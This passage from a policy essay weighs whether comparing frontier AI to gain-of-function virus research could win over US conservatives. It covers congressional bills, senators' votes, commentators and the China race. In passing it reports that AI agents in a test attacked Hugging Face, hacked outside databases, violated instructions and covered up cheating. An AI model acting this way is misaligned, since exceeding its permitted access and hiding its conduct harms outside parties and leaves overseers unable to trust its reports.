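- Nobody could release such a system without meeting these obligations. The fine would be at least $1 million for each day of a violation, or $365 million over a year.
- Within 360 days, the energy secretary would recommend a permanent system of oversight to Congress, including licensing requirements.
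- The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

The bill sets no standard that a system must meet, so a developer could cooperate fully, receive an alarming report and release the system anyway. Paul's virology board, by contrast, could block a federal agency from funding an experiment. The bill would also require the department to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise. Those options would include nationalization, which is surprising in a Republican senator's bill.

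The release ban covers only systems that leave the developer's custody, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, not as a commercial product. The duty to take part in the program could begin before release, because the definition of a developer includes someone taking steps to start a training run.

Hawley's threshold also partly addresses Paul's worry about doctors. Ordinary software for checking prescriptions takes far less computing power to train than the threshold, so the bill wouldn't cover it. But the bill also covers anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, which might include a company that heavily adapted a frontier model for hospitals. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a law approving it, which should reassure a senator who dislikes open-ended mandates.

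The three bills differ in whom they cover and what they allow the government to stop:

| Bill | Who must comply | Who makes the main safety decision | What the government could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paul's Risky Research Review Act | Federal agencies that fund high-risk life-science research | An independent federal board | Funding for research that the board rejects |
| Hawley's AI evaluation bill | Developers of AI systems above the computing threshold | The developer, after federal testing | The release of a system whose developer won't take part |
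| Kennedy's shutdown bill | Companies that sell advanced AI models | The company that holds the switch | The sale of models with no shutdown mechanism, presumably |

Hawley's case for the bill rests on distrust of technology companies. When he introduced it, he said that the risks of Big Tech's new AI systems were growing "unchecked and underreported" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First*, 2025). He had made similar arguments since at least 2023, when he and Blumenthal published a framework that called for an independent body to license developers of sophisticated AI.

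In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote. In their letter, they cited swarms of AI agents that had hacked into public websites and argued that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley made this complaint about self-regulation without mentioning viruses. His record shows that a conservative can be hard on both Fauci and AI companies, but not that the first attitude led to the second.

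A year after the bill went to Cruz's Commerce Committee, it still hadn't received a vote. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that senators didn't expect it or Kennedy's bill to advance. By late September, the only AI measure that Congress might plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one about electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

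### The 99–1 vote on state AI laws

All six virology critics have cast one vote that seems to put them on the side of AI regulation. In 2025 some Republicans wanted to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws, and the House put a ten-year freeze into Trump's budget bill. Cruz wrote a Senate version that would have required states taking money from a $42.5 billion federal broadband program to pause enforcement, according to Privacy Daily's *Paul Joins Growing Republican Senate Opposition to AI Moratorium Proposal* (2025).

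On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Cruz voted to remove it and that only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Because Cruz voted to remove a freeze he had written, a vote to remove it is poor evidence of what any other senator thought.

The result was so lopsided because the freeze was already beaten. By the night before the vote, a compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had fallen through, and at least four Republicans were on record against the freeze, according to Privacy Daily's *State Lawmakers Renew Bipartisan AI Effort After Moratorium Fails in Senate* (2025). If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus also opposed it, there were at least 51 votes to remove it.

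Republicans who still liked the freeze could no longer save it, and defending it would have hurt them politically. PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* reported that most Republican governors had signed a letter against it, as had parents whose children died after being harmed online. If 50 senators privately favored the freeze, at least 49 of them voted against it anyway, and the roll call doesn't distinguish them from the senators who really opposed it.

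Even a sincere vote to remove the freeze was about who may regulate AI, so a senator who wanted states to make their own decisions could cast one and still oppose every federal rule.

Statements from June, when the result was still uncertain, are better evidence. Hawley and Paul both publicly opposed the freeze that month. Paul's concern was federal overreach, according to Techyes' *Senate drops AI moratorium budget bill*, which appears to reproduce a press report. If that was his concern, his two best-known interventions on AI are consistent. He didn't want Washington to stop the states from regulating AI or to regulate it itself in one evening. He may also dislike part of the bill that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were discussing, because it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks.

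### Cutting off money and regulating companies

A critic of virology might resist AI rules because they expand the government's role. The NIH pays for experiments, so a senator who wants fewer of them can vote to end the funding, which shrinks the government and requires few new inspectors or licenses. Frontier AI runs mostly on private money, so to limit it, Congress has to tell companies what they may build or sell. Conservatives who favor small government have opposed that kind of regulation for decades.

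This explanation fits Marshall and Ernst, who wanted to cut off grants and have no known bill on frontier AI. It fits Paul less well. He has sponsored the Risky Research Review Act, which would create a new federal agency, in two successive Congresses, so he can't be opposed to every new oversight body.

But that agency would supervise only the government's own spending, so he can support it and still think that Washington should not have a role in approving private research. He may also have left out private laboratories only because including them would have lost him votes, and he has made no known statement that settles the question.

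One way to find out would be to ask Paul whether he would support a law against dangerous gain-of-function research that covers privately funded work. The officials who wrote the July 2026 policy admitted that they would need a new law to stop such research at every American institution. If Paul supported one, he would be accepting that the government may restrict what a private organization does with its own money when the danger is great enough. Limits on frontier AI depend on the same principle, so he would then have to argue about how dangerous AI is. If he opposed the law, the comparison would be nearly useless on him, because he would be rejecting the same kind of limit for virology.

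Hawley and Kennedy, both conservatives, would put duties on private companies. Paul's position may come from a dislike of regulation, but other critics of gain-of-function research could still be persuaded.

### Limits that work through federal money

Advocates could also look for a remedy that resembles defunding. The government buys AI services and subsidizes some of the industries that AI depends on, for example through the $280 billion semiconductor and research law of 2022. The government could attach conditions to such purchases and subsidies.

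The Trump administration recently put pressure on private suppliers of synthetic DNA through their customers. Under a White House policy of November 5, 2026, anyone who receives federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check who is ordering and which sequences they want, according to the Congressional Research Service. A supplier that won't get certified loses the business of every laboratory that depends on federal grants.

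The government could require its agencies, contractors and grant recipients to use AI models only from developers that accept independent testing and report serious incidents. A developer that refused would lose its government contracts and its sales to contractors and grant recipients.

Whether a developer would agree depends on the cost. In an invented example, the government-linked customers covered by the rule bring a developer $2 billion a year in profit. Independent tests would cost it $50 million, and the delay to its releases would cost another $500 million. The developer accepts the tests because $550 million is less than the $2 billion it would lose by refusing. If the rule instead required it to hold back its next model for a year, at a cost of $20 billion, it would drop those customers and release the model.

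Conditions on federal money could therefore plausibly secure testing and incident reports, but probably not the "speed limits" that Borelli wants. A company with no customers linked to the government could ignore the conditions, a gap that already exists in virology. A rule about which products people may buy would also miss systems that a developer uses only internally, unless certification depended on how the developer handled those too.

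It is unclear whether Paul would vote for this rule. He rejected Cruz's freeze even though the Senate version was also a condition on federal money, but that condition restrained states rather than companies. His question about doctors would come up again, because many hospitals receive federal funds. To win his vote, the rule would have to define its recipients narrowly, perhaps starting with federal agencies and their largest contractors. Paul could accept a narrower rule more easily, but a developer could also refuse it more easily.

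### The exemption for computational research

The Trump administration chose not to ban purely computational research in its virology policy, although AI can now help design biological agents. The Congressional Research Service notes that the exemption covers the development of models and software that someone might use to design new agents.

Suppose a university team uses an AI model to work out which mutations would help a flu virus spread. The policy doesn't prohibit the calculation, but the team can't use federal money to make the virus if that work meets the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

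Even where AI and gain-of-function research overlap, the administration applied its limit to the physical organism. The November DNA policy takes the same approach, placing duties on suppliers and their customers but not necessarily on the developers of the AI models that produce the designs. Dean Ball argued for much the same division when he said governments should regulate matter and not "bits".

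The exemption is a limited setback for the comparison. The officials were writing rules for the life sciences, not deciding whether frontier AI is safe. They also had a good reason to treat designs leniently, because a design on a computer can't infect anyone. Somebody has to make and test the virus, and many AI-generated designs may not work. An AI agent can break into a company's network without a laboratory, so that reason doesn't apply to it. But an advocate who argues this stresses a difference between AI and viruses, when the comparison was supposed to show how alike they are.

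The exemption ends when a foreign "entity of concern", such as an institution tied to a country of concern, takes part. The same calculation can then fall under the ban, even though it is no more dangerous. This rule will satisfy conservatives whose main complaint about Wuhan is that American money helped a Chinese laboratory, but it offers no precedent for restraining an American AI company that works alone.

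### After the midterms

The November elections took away much of the virology critics' power. In Kansas, Marshall lost to Adam Hamilton, a Methodist pastor, by 46.1% to 50.9%, according to Financial Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026). Another Democrat, Josh Turek, won the Iowa seat that Ernst is giving up. When Democrats take over the Senate in January, Paul will lose the chair of the Homeland Security committee and control of its agenda. Gary Peters, his main Democratic partner on the virology bill, is also retiring.

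Hawley's and Kennedy's bills, like Paul's, will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes them first. If the bills expire, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. As of mid-November, Congress had enacted no law giving the federal government broad authority over AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will still need Republican votes to pass an AI bill. The Indian Express' *US midterm election results 2026* (2026) reported that Democrats and their allies had 54 seats the day after the election, with Alaska and Mississippi undecided. They would therefore need four to six Republicans.

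Trump's veto is a much higher barrier. He vowed on election night to veto legislation from a Democratic Congress, according to CityNews' *Democrats win U.S. Senate, ending Republican dominance by harnessing voters’ frustration* (2026), and he had already suggested he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which in the Senate is 67 votes if everyone is present, so Democrats would need 11 to 13 Republicans.

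Four of the six virology critics will be in the new Senate. Hawley and Kennedy already want rules for AI companies, so the comparison could give them a line for speeches but wouldn't win new votes. The votes it might win are those of Paul, Johnson and any less prominent Republicans who dislike risky virology. Johnson's views on frontier AI are largely unknown, but Paul has said what he would accept. An advocate who wants Paul's vote could start by asking him to set up the study committee he offered Kennedy, with a deadline for its recommendations.

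## Opposite lessons that conservatives draw from COVID for AI

Conservatives who agree about Fauci and Wuhan can still disagree about AI, because they can draw opposite lessons from the pandemic. One is that experts took risks with everyone's lives while nobody outside could stop them, so AI companies need outside limits. The other is that experts and officials used fear to gain power and silence their critics, so warnings about AI deserve suspicion. People who compare AI development to gain-of-function research want their audience to draw the first lesson, but some listeners will draw the second.

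### The two arguments

The argument for outside limits goes roughly like this:

1. Virologists did experiments that could have started a pandemic.
2. They and the officials who paid them also decided whether the experiments were safe enough.
3. People who judge their own work tend to underestimate its risks and hide their mistakes.
4. AI companies do work that could cause a catastrophe, and they largely judge its safety themselves.
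5. So somebody outside the companies should be able to check the work and, if necessary, stop it.

The argument for suspicion starts from the same years:

1. During the pandemic, officials and experts warned of a catastrophe.
2. They used people's fear to justify school closures and vaccine mandates, and they treated critics as dangerous.
3. Some of what they dismissed, such as the lab-leak hypothesis, was at least reasonable.
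4. Experts now warn of an AI catastrophe and want new powers over the technology.
5. So they are probably exaggerating, and nobody should give them the powers.

COVID-19 provides no evidence for the fourth premise of the first argument, so someone can accept all of its claims about the virologists and still reject the conclusion.

The second argument's conclusion doesn't follow, because a warning can benefit the person who gives it and still be true. Officials may have exploited the fear of COVID-19, but the virus killed more than a million Americans. That history is a better reason to be careful with new government powers than to think the danger of AI is fake.

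The arguments also rely on different parts of the COVID story. In the dispute about laboratories, the leading experts were reassuring and their critics were alarmed, but the roles were reversed in the dispute about lockdowns. A conservative who has learned not to trust the experts therefore can't apply that lesson to AI until he decides who the experts are. They could be the people who build AI or the people who warn about it, and some, like Dario Amodei, do both.

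### Malone's case against restricting AI

Robert Malone, a physician who did early research on mRNA and later became a prominent critic of the COVID-19 vaccines, has written the most developed known version of the second argument. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with strict safeguards on biology, in June 2026 and gave a small number of trusted organizations a version without those safeguards. Malone objects to this policy in Malone News' *The AI They Don't Want You to Have* (2026), arguing that such restrictions keep powerful AI from independent scientists and small laboratories while governments and their favored institutions go on using it.

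He asks what those institutions have done to earn trust. Federal agencies spent years funding and defending gain-of-function research, he writes, and it took subpoenas and lawsuits to get basic facts out of them. In his view, Congress showed that it could investigate, but not that it could govern. He also notes that prosecutors charged two NIH researchers this year over the alleged smuggling of biological materials, including mpox samples. He argues that "the government" is a sprawl of agencies, contractors, universities and military laboratories rather than a single thing that anyone could put in charge, so giving it control "merely changes the location of the problem".

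Malone assumes that AI will help people build dangerous organisms, and he asks why any company is allowed to go ahead with technology that its own executives describe as an unprecedented biological risk. Borelli could have asked the same question. Malone already accepts most of the argument for outside limits, but he can't think of an overseer he would trust.

Rand Paul, whose investigation Malone cites, looked at the same record and proposed a new independent oversight board with a veto. His proposal seems better than giving up on oversight, if the old system failed because the reviewers worked in the same department as the funders. Malone also overstates the record when he says there is "strong evidence" that American-supported research contributed to work relevant to the virus's development. The federal audit of the grants didn't link them to the pandemic.

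He also argues that restricting access to AI removes public oversight. This has some merit, because outside researchers who can use a model can at least test what it can do. But letting everyone ask Fable how to alter a virus wouldn't reveal what a military laboratory was asking it.

The biggest gap is that Malone considers how trustworthy the approved users are and ignores how few of them there are. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 100 approved institutions have an unrestricted model, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster with it in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is:

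1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

Now suppose that a million members of the public have the model, and each is a thousand times less likely to cause a disaster. The chance becomes:

1 − 0.999999¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Because there are 10,000 times as many ordinary users as approved institutions, the two risks are equal only if an institution is about 10,000 times as dangerous as an ordinary user. Malone could reply that institutions have laboratories and most people don't, which might account for much of that factor. But he would have to argue for that, and listing government failures doesn't show that institutions are so much more dangerous.

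His fear that officials will decide who gets AI is plausible. On June 12, Anthropic announced that the government had ordered it to cut off Fable for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. An anonymous biologist, in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, thinks the company is partly to blame because it compared AI to nuclear weapons and asked for regulation. Anthropic replied that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026).

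A conservative who fears arbitrary officials has a good reason to want such a law, since officials acted anyway without one. In *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht shares much of Malone's worry. He thinks governments will inevitably take more control of a technology with real security risks, and that trusting them blindly could leave intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees in control of frontier AI. He wants security measures that spread some of the power, which Malone could support without changing his mind about the NIH.

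### When the danger disappears

The commentator Mike Adams, who is well outside the conservative mainstream, goes much further than Malone. In *There Is No Rogue AI*, Adams (2026) writes that the political class used 9/11 to pass the Patriot Act and COVID-19 to impose vaccine mandates, digital health passes and censorship. He thinks the political class is now using AI in the same way. He says that every supposed case of rogue AI traces back to a human's instructions.

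That is hard to reconcile with the attack on Hugging Face. In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two skeptics of catastrophe talk see little evidence that the AI agents had a will of their own. But they report that the agents violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, and they add that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

Adams expects someone to stage a cyberattack on the banks or the power grid and blame it on AI. People who believe him will take a real attack as proof that he was right, so even a "lab leak" from an AI company could not change their minds. In *The AI Arms Race Is Outpacing Our Freedom*, published in his healthranger newsletter, he also predicts a clampdown on computing "faster than COVID", which he says elites will justify by the fear of a mad scientist making a super-virus in his basement. Adams sees the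 engineered virus itself as a scare story, so comparing AI to one can only make him more suspicious.

Some writers attack AI safety advocates as a self-appointed elite without relying on the pandemic to make their case. The Dossier's *AI Is for All Americans, Not Just the Gatekeepers* calls them a "small, credentialed priesthood" and likens them to the council in Ayn Rand's novella *Anthem* that wants to destroy a new electric light because it threatens the Department of Candles.

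### Trump's "hoax" and the accord

President Trump also calls the warnings fake, but he doesn't seem to have learned this from COVID. In September 2026 he wrote, "I am the Hoax Buster," and compared fears about AI with climate change and his two impeachments, according to Salon's *“Hoax”: Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) adds the Russia investigation. Neither article includes COVID-19 among his comparisons. It would have been an awkward example for him, since he was president when the lockdowns began and his administration paid to speed up the vaccines.

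Trump also wrote of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers that only China was happy about, and said the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies, according to The Journal's *Trump dismisses AI fears as a ‘hoax’*. As EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* points out, he wasn't denying that government has a role. He rejected demands for much more regulation because he was relying on existing powers and a president's judgment. People who think officials abused their emergency powers in 2020 should find this worrying even if they trust Trump, because his successor will inherit the same powers.

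His allies mostly agreed with him. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said "we've all seen this movie before", meaning that a catastrophe appears 49 days before an election and the media get worked up. He too compared the alarm to warnings about climate change. RedState, a conservative site, sided with him. David Sacks, an influential AI adviser to Trump, has blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Vice President Vance was suspicious for another reason. He found it weird that so many AI companies were begging to be regulated, and said it felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

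A PJ Media writer disagreed with other conservatives and thought it unhelpful to call the warnings a manufactured hoax when the stakes were so high. The writer offered a conservative argument for regulating AI that doesn't rely on an expert class: exploding steamboats killed thousands of people on the Mississippi before the Steamboat Act of 1852 helped reduce accidents.

Days before Trump's posts, Fox News' *Bioweapon threat exposed as Anthropic sounds alarm on foreign actors* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that researchers outside the United States had used its Claude models to plan gain-of-function experiments on bird flu and other dangerous agents. Fox News apparently trusted an AI company's warning when it was about foreign virologists.

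On September 29, about two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding".

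The accord changed little for the companies, which can still largely judge their own work. It matters more as a signal to Republicans. In mid-September, a Republican who wanted checks on AI had to contradict the president, but by October he could say he wanted to write the president's accord into law.

### Bannon's case for disclosure

Steve Bannon wants limits on AI, but his argument doesn't rely on the pandemic. In a statement to Axios quoted by The Journal, he said the "Oligarchs" were finally having to admit they had lied from the beginning about the dangers of developing AI with no guardrails. He made the statement before an event with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders to call for "pro-human" AI.

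Bannon takes the companies' warnings as a confession, whereas Vance sees them as a trick. If the companies knew about the dangers and lied, the obvious remedy is to force them to disclose what they know. The accusation closely resembles the complaint that Fauci's circle said one thing in private and another in public. But neither Bannon nor Joe Allen, an ally on the subject who covers technology for Bannon's *War Room* broadcast, is known to have used virology to make the case.

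Bannon probably doesn't need the comparison. His villains are rich men who stand to profit, while Fauci was a government scientist, and attacking Fauci would be odd at an event with Sanders. Bannon's charge of lying is overstated, though, because at least one of the people he accuses had been warning the public. Amodei had called for a slower pace before he did so again in September.

### Wain-Hobson on the AI companies

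Simon Wain-Hobson connects the two subjects and favors outside limits. He shouldn't be counted as a conservative, since he objects as a virologist who thinks his colleagues are reckless. Biosafety Now, the group he writes for, seems politically mixed. An unsigned and hostile article on The Skeptics' Guide notes that Richard Ebright, who had supported partial lockdowns and vaccine mandates, invited Jay Bhattacharya, one of the best-known opponents of lockdowns, to join the group.

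In *Anthropic Park*, Wain-Hobson reviews the five cases of biological misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September. In one, a grant application proposed to make the chikungunya virus spread better and evade immunity, then to pass it through live animals and keep the most harmful variants. The work was planned for a military research institute. In another, a researcher planned to adapt bird flu to mammals, much as Fouchier and Kawaoka had done.

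He is most bothered that the users hid who they were. Virologists sign their papers and grant proposals, he writes, so anyone who won't identify themselves to an AI company should lose access. He would apply the same rule to people ordering DNA. He also wants publishers or someone else to tag the old bird flu papers electronically, so that Claude can leave them out of its work. He calls the spread of published virus sequences a "virtual lab leak", because a skilled person can now make a virus from its sequence.

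He is too quick to assume the worst. He writes that the only reason to do the chikungunya work today is to threaten or do harm. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that such research can be legitimate, and quotes Klein saying that "we don't know" whether this work was for a weapon. Hiding from Anthropic is also weaker evidence of bad intent than he thinks. The company doesn't offer its models everywhere, so an innocent scientist in an unsupported country would have to hide to use them. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help.

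Still, in a later essay, Wain-Hobson quotes an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and replies that the percentage doesn't matter, since even 1% would be terrible and would call for "stops". He says people dismissed the catastrophic risks of virology for more than a decade before anyone took them seriously, and he sees the people warning about AI as being where he was in 2012.

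Wain-Hobson also questions claims about what AI can do. When a biosecurity specialist said on a podcast that AI could start a pandemic, he asked how she knew and pointed out that only 16 of 285 viruses that scientists had built from AI designs were viable. He was surprised that none of the three guests thought preventing an AI-designed bioweapon was the government's job. He thought it "terrific" that the administration took on that responsibility in its July policy.

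### China

Critics of virology cite the Wuhan laboratory as a reason to stop dangerous research, and Trump's 2025 order began by cutting off funding for such research in China. In the AI debate, however, competition with China becomes a reason to continue. "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Trump wrote in September. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told him that predictions of doom were inconsistent with America winning the race.

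Opposing gain-of-function research while supporting AI development isn't simply a double standard, because a country that stops developing AI might fall behind in weapons, science and wealth. Hardly anyone believes that the United States would lose much if another country knew more about making bird flu spread between ferrets, so stopping American experiments removes some danger and sacrifices little, even if Chinese laboratories carry on.

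People also draw opposite conclusions from the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that showed it could match many American capabilities at far lower cost than experts had expected. Malone concludes that restricting AI in the United States won't keep it from hostile countries. Connor Leahy, writing in the conservative British magazine The Spectator, concludes that any American lead is a "fleeting illusion" as long as research is unrestricted, because other countries will have each innovation within months. He wants a global ban on dangerous work toward AGI (AI that can match people across most tasks).

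A verified agreement would answer the objection, because both countries would slow down and neither would gain on the other. Whether the United States should want one depends on how likely China is to cheat. Suppose a catastrophe would cost 100 units, and invent the other numbers:

| What happens | Expected cost of catastrophe | Cost of delay or a lost lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both countries race | 10 (a 10% chance) | 0 | 10 |
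| The United States slows down alone | 8 (an 8% chance) | 20 | 28 |
| Both slow down | 3 (a 3% chance) | 2 | 5 |

If China cheats without being caught, the United States is in the same position as if it had slowed down alone. With q as the chance of that, the agreement is better than racing when:

5 × (1 − q) + 28 × q < 10

So q has to be below about 22%. If losing the lead would do 100 units of harm instead of 20, q has to be below about 5%. Someone who fears China more therefore needs better verification. Someone who agrees with Dean Ball that the chance of catastrophe is about 0.01% should reject even an agreement that nobody could break, because the delay would do more expected harm than the risk of catastrophe.

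Verification would be hard. Inspectors could find and count the chips in a large data center, but they couldn't easily tell what the chips were computing. Cheaper methods like DeepSeek's would let a cheat do more in a small, unnoticed building. A trained model is also a file that someone can copy and hide. The treaty that bans biological weapons is a discouraging precedent because it has no real means of enforcement. Malone suspects that the United States prefers it that way because inspectors might look at American laboratories too.

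The comparison with virology makes an international agreement that includes China harder to sell to conservatives. A speaker who has just told them that Beijing hid the truth about a laboratory in Wuhan must then ask them to accept a deal with Beijing. He can say that this is why the deal needs inspectors, but his listeners may reasonably conclude that a government which obstructed one investigation will obstruct the next. Kamala Harris has also called for such an agreement, which makes it harder still to win conservatives over.

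### Who is likely to draw which lesson

No pollster has asked conservatives which of the two lessons they draw, so the best available evidence is what prominent people in each camp have said.

Conservatives who entered politics out of anger at vaccine mandates will probably be suspicious of warnings about AI. Words like "license", "emergency" and "trusted partners" will remind them of 2021. They might accept a law that restrains officials as well as companies, requires test results to be published, and allows the government's decisions to be challenged in court. Malone would be a good messenger for such a law because he already accepts that AI is dangerous. Readers who follow Adams probably can't be persuaded.

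Party loyalists will follow Trump's position, so the accord is the best place to start with them. An advocate can ask for the outside auditor that Trump has already endorsed.

Vance and Sacks suspect that warnings about AI serve somebody's interests. Telling a story about Fauci doesn't address that suspicion, but rules that applied only to the largest developers and exempted small competitors might. Altman and Amodei are the worst people to call for such rules, because their calls for regulation made Vance suspicious.

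Conservatives who care most about national security are harder to predict. Fox's story suggests that they will believe warnings about foreigners misusing American AI, and those warnings support controls on who can use it. But fear of China also makes them want to build it faster. They would probably listen to a retired general talk about the risk of losing control of a weapon before they listened to anyone talk about the NIH.

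Bannon's followers already want limits, and the virus comparison could only distract them.

Ordinary Republican voters, most of whom already want more regulation of AI, may not have drawn either lesson. Mentioning the pandemic could remind them of school closures as easily as of Wuhan. If an advocate brings it up, the best messenger may be someone like Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Vance's suspicion of companies that ask for regulation doesn't apply to someone who has left one, and conservatives who admire the doctors who broke with Fauci might see Coxon as a similar dissenter.

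## What the comparison could cost on the left

Democrats worry about AI more than Republicans do, and from January 2027 they will run both chambers of Congress. Comparing AI development to gain-of-function research could reduce their support for AI safety. Democrats, scientists and public-health workers who know the phrase "gain-of-function" from the campaign against Anthony Fauci may decide that warnings about AI are the same kind of claim as the accusations against him.

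Some would react this way just because the phrase comes from the other side. Others would think the comparison through and conclude that the government shouldn't restrict AI. Most Democrats in YouGov's survey opposed restricting gain-of-function research. Someone who thinks the government should leave virologists alone, and then accepts that AI developers do the same kind of work, has a reason to leave AI developers alone too. Tactful wording would help only with the first reaction.

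The damage might not show up in polls. A Democratic senator could keep supporting AI safety tests but refuse to share a podium with people who want Fauci prosecuted. Hardly anyone has used the comparison, so nobody has measured any of these effects.

### Where the parties disagree

The parties disagree less about where the virus came from than about what to do. In March 2020, the Pew Research Center found that 37% of Republicans and 21% of Democrats thought the virus came from a laboratory. The figures were 59% and 52% in a Politico and Harvard poll in the summer of 2021, and 85% and 53% in an Economist/YouGov poll in early 2023. The questions differed across the three polls, so the trend is rough, but most Democrats accepted a laboratory origin in both later polls.

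Trust in scientists has split the parties more clearly. In April 2020, about nine in ten Democrats and more than eight in ten Republicans had at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's interest. By October 2024, the share had barely changed among Democrats, at 88%, but had fallen to 66% among Republicans, according to Pew's *Public Trust in Scientists and Views on Their Role in Policymaking* (2024).

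The words "lab leak" won't necessarily offend a Democrat, but a story about lying scientists probably will. At the July 2026 hearing, Rand Paul said that Fauci had promoted a natural origin in public while privately aware of a "mountain of evidence" for a laboratory origin (Paul, 2026, *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul*). A Democrat can think a leak is likely and still find this charge unfair, because the intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin.

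### Cues from the other side

Stephen Nicholson's *Polarizing Cues* (2012) describes survey experiments from the 2008 presidential campaign that told people John McCain or Barack Obama supported a policy. Support from their own party's candidate did little to persuade people, but support from the other party's candidate turned them against the policy. President Bush's endorsement also turned Democrats against a policy without winning over Republicans. Party labels didn't have this effect, so people seem to be reacting against the politicians themselves.

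Barber and Pope's later experiment with Trump's name found that many Republicans followed him, so a leader can sometimes persuade his own side. But that result doesn't reduce the worry about the other side's reaction.

Borelli's Washington Examiner article contains this kind of cue when it presents Trump as the leader who stepped in on virology and could do so again on AI. Nicholson's finding applies directly to that passage, because the passage ties a policy to a president whom most Democrats dislike. The finding applies less directly to Fauci, who appears as a villain and never led a party. An editor who wanted to make the article less likely to put off Democrats should probably cut the praise of Trump first.

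Advocates who aim the comparison only at conservatives could still face a backlash if Democrats see it. In *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (2013), Eitan Hersh and Brian Schaffner tested messages in which a candidate appealed to a particular group of voters. Members of the group rarely preferred these to a general message, and people outside the group who saw them punished the candidate enough to cancel out the gains. Participants were judging candidates, not policies, so the equivalent for AI would be a loss of trust in the organization that sent the message.

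An attack on Fauci written for conservatives can also reach readers on the left, because messages spread beyond their first audience. In August 2026 the molecular biologist Alina Chan published an essay on laboratory safety in the New York Times, whose readers are mostly not conservatives. That same week The Defender, the news site of the anti-vaccine group Children's Health Defense, quoted it at length. The Argentine newspaper La Nación ran a Spanish version, *Advertencia de una experta*.

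A campaign that repeats the comparison in public also probably can't keep it among conservatives. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it places the comparison in 20 conservative outlets, and that each time there is a 10% chance that a national outlet picks it up. The chance that no national outlet ever does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%.

It is safer for an advocate to make the comparison in a private meeting with a Republican senator, which may also be where it is most useful. But if the senator likes it enough to use it in a speech, people on the left will hear it too.

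Mentioning Wuhan could also change people's views on China or coronavirus research rather than on AI. In *Framing the Origins of COVID-19* (2020), Toby Bolsen, Risa Palm and Justin Kingsland gave people different accounts of where the virus came from. The accounts affected what people believed about its origin, and those beliefs were associated with their views on punishing China and on funding coronavirus research. An advocate who wants an AI agreement with Beijing should be especially wary of a message that leaves people wanting to punish China.

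### What Democrats have proposed on AI

The left has a lot to withdraw. On September 3, 2026, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced plans for a bill that would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. They define superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive abilities, or one that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

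The second half of that definition resembles the list of forbidden outcomes that Max Tegmark suggested to Dean Ball. Ball's objection applies to the first half, because it could cover a useful model that isn't dangerous.

Their proposal is much closer to the federal ban on dangerous virus research than Borelli's speed limits are. So the politicians whose AI policy best fits the comparison are on the left, where support for restricting virus research is weakest.

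Other Democrats have Republican partners. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts introduced the Frontier Act in July with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to WLRN, the bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who could license independent organizations to assess AI companies. The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's development work if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and a company that ignored the order could face civil or criminal penalties. Hawley's and Kennedy's bills mostly lack this kind of power to stop work.

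Ted Lieu of California and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have a bill that would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way to shut them down. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, want the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to find and control AI agents. They cited the attack on Hugging Face as their reason.

Obernolte, Moran and Lawler all signed on to AI bills, and the virus comparison isn't known to have influenced them. Using Fauci as the main example of reckless technology would gain little with them, and Trahan, Lieu and Gottheimer would find it awkward to explain to their constituents. Democrats will also lack the votes to pass most bills in the Senate on their own, so an advocate would need another Republican for each Democrat who drops out.

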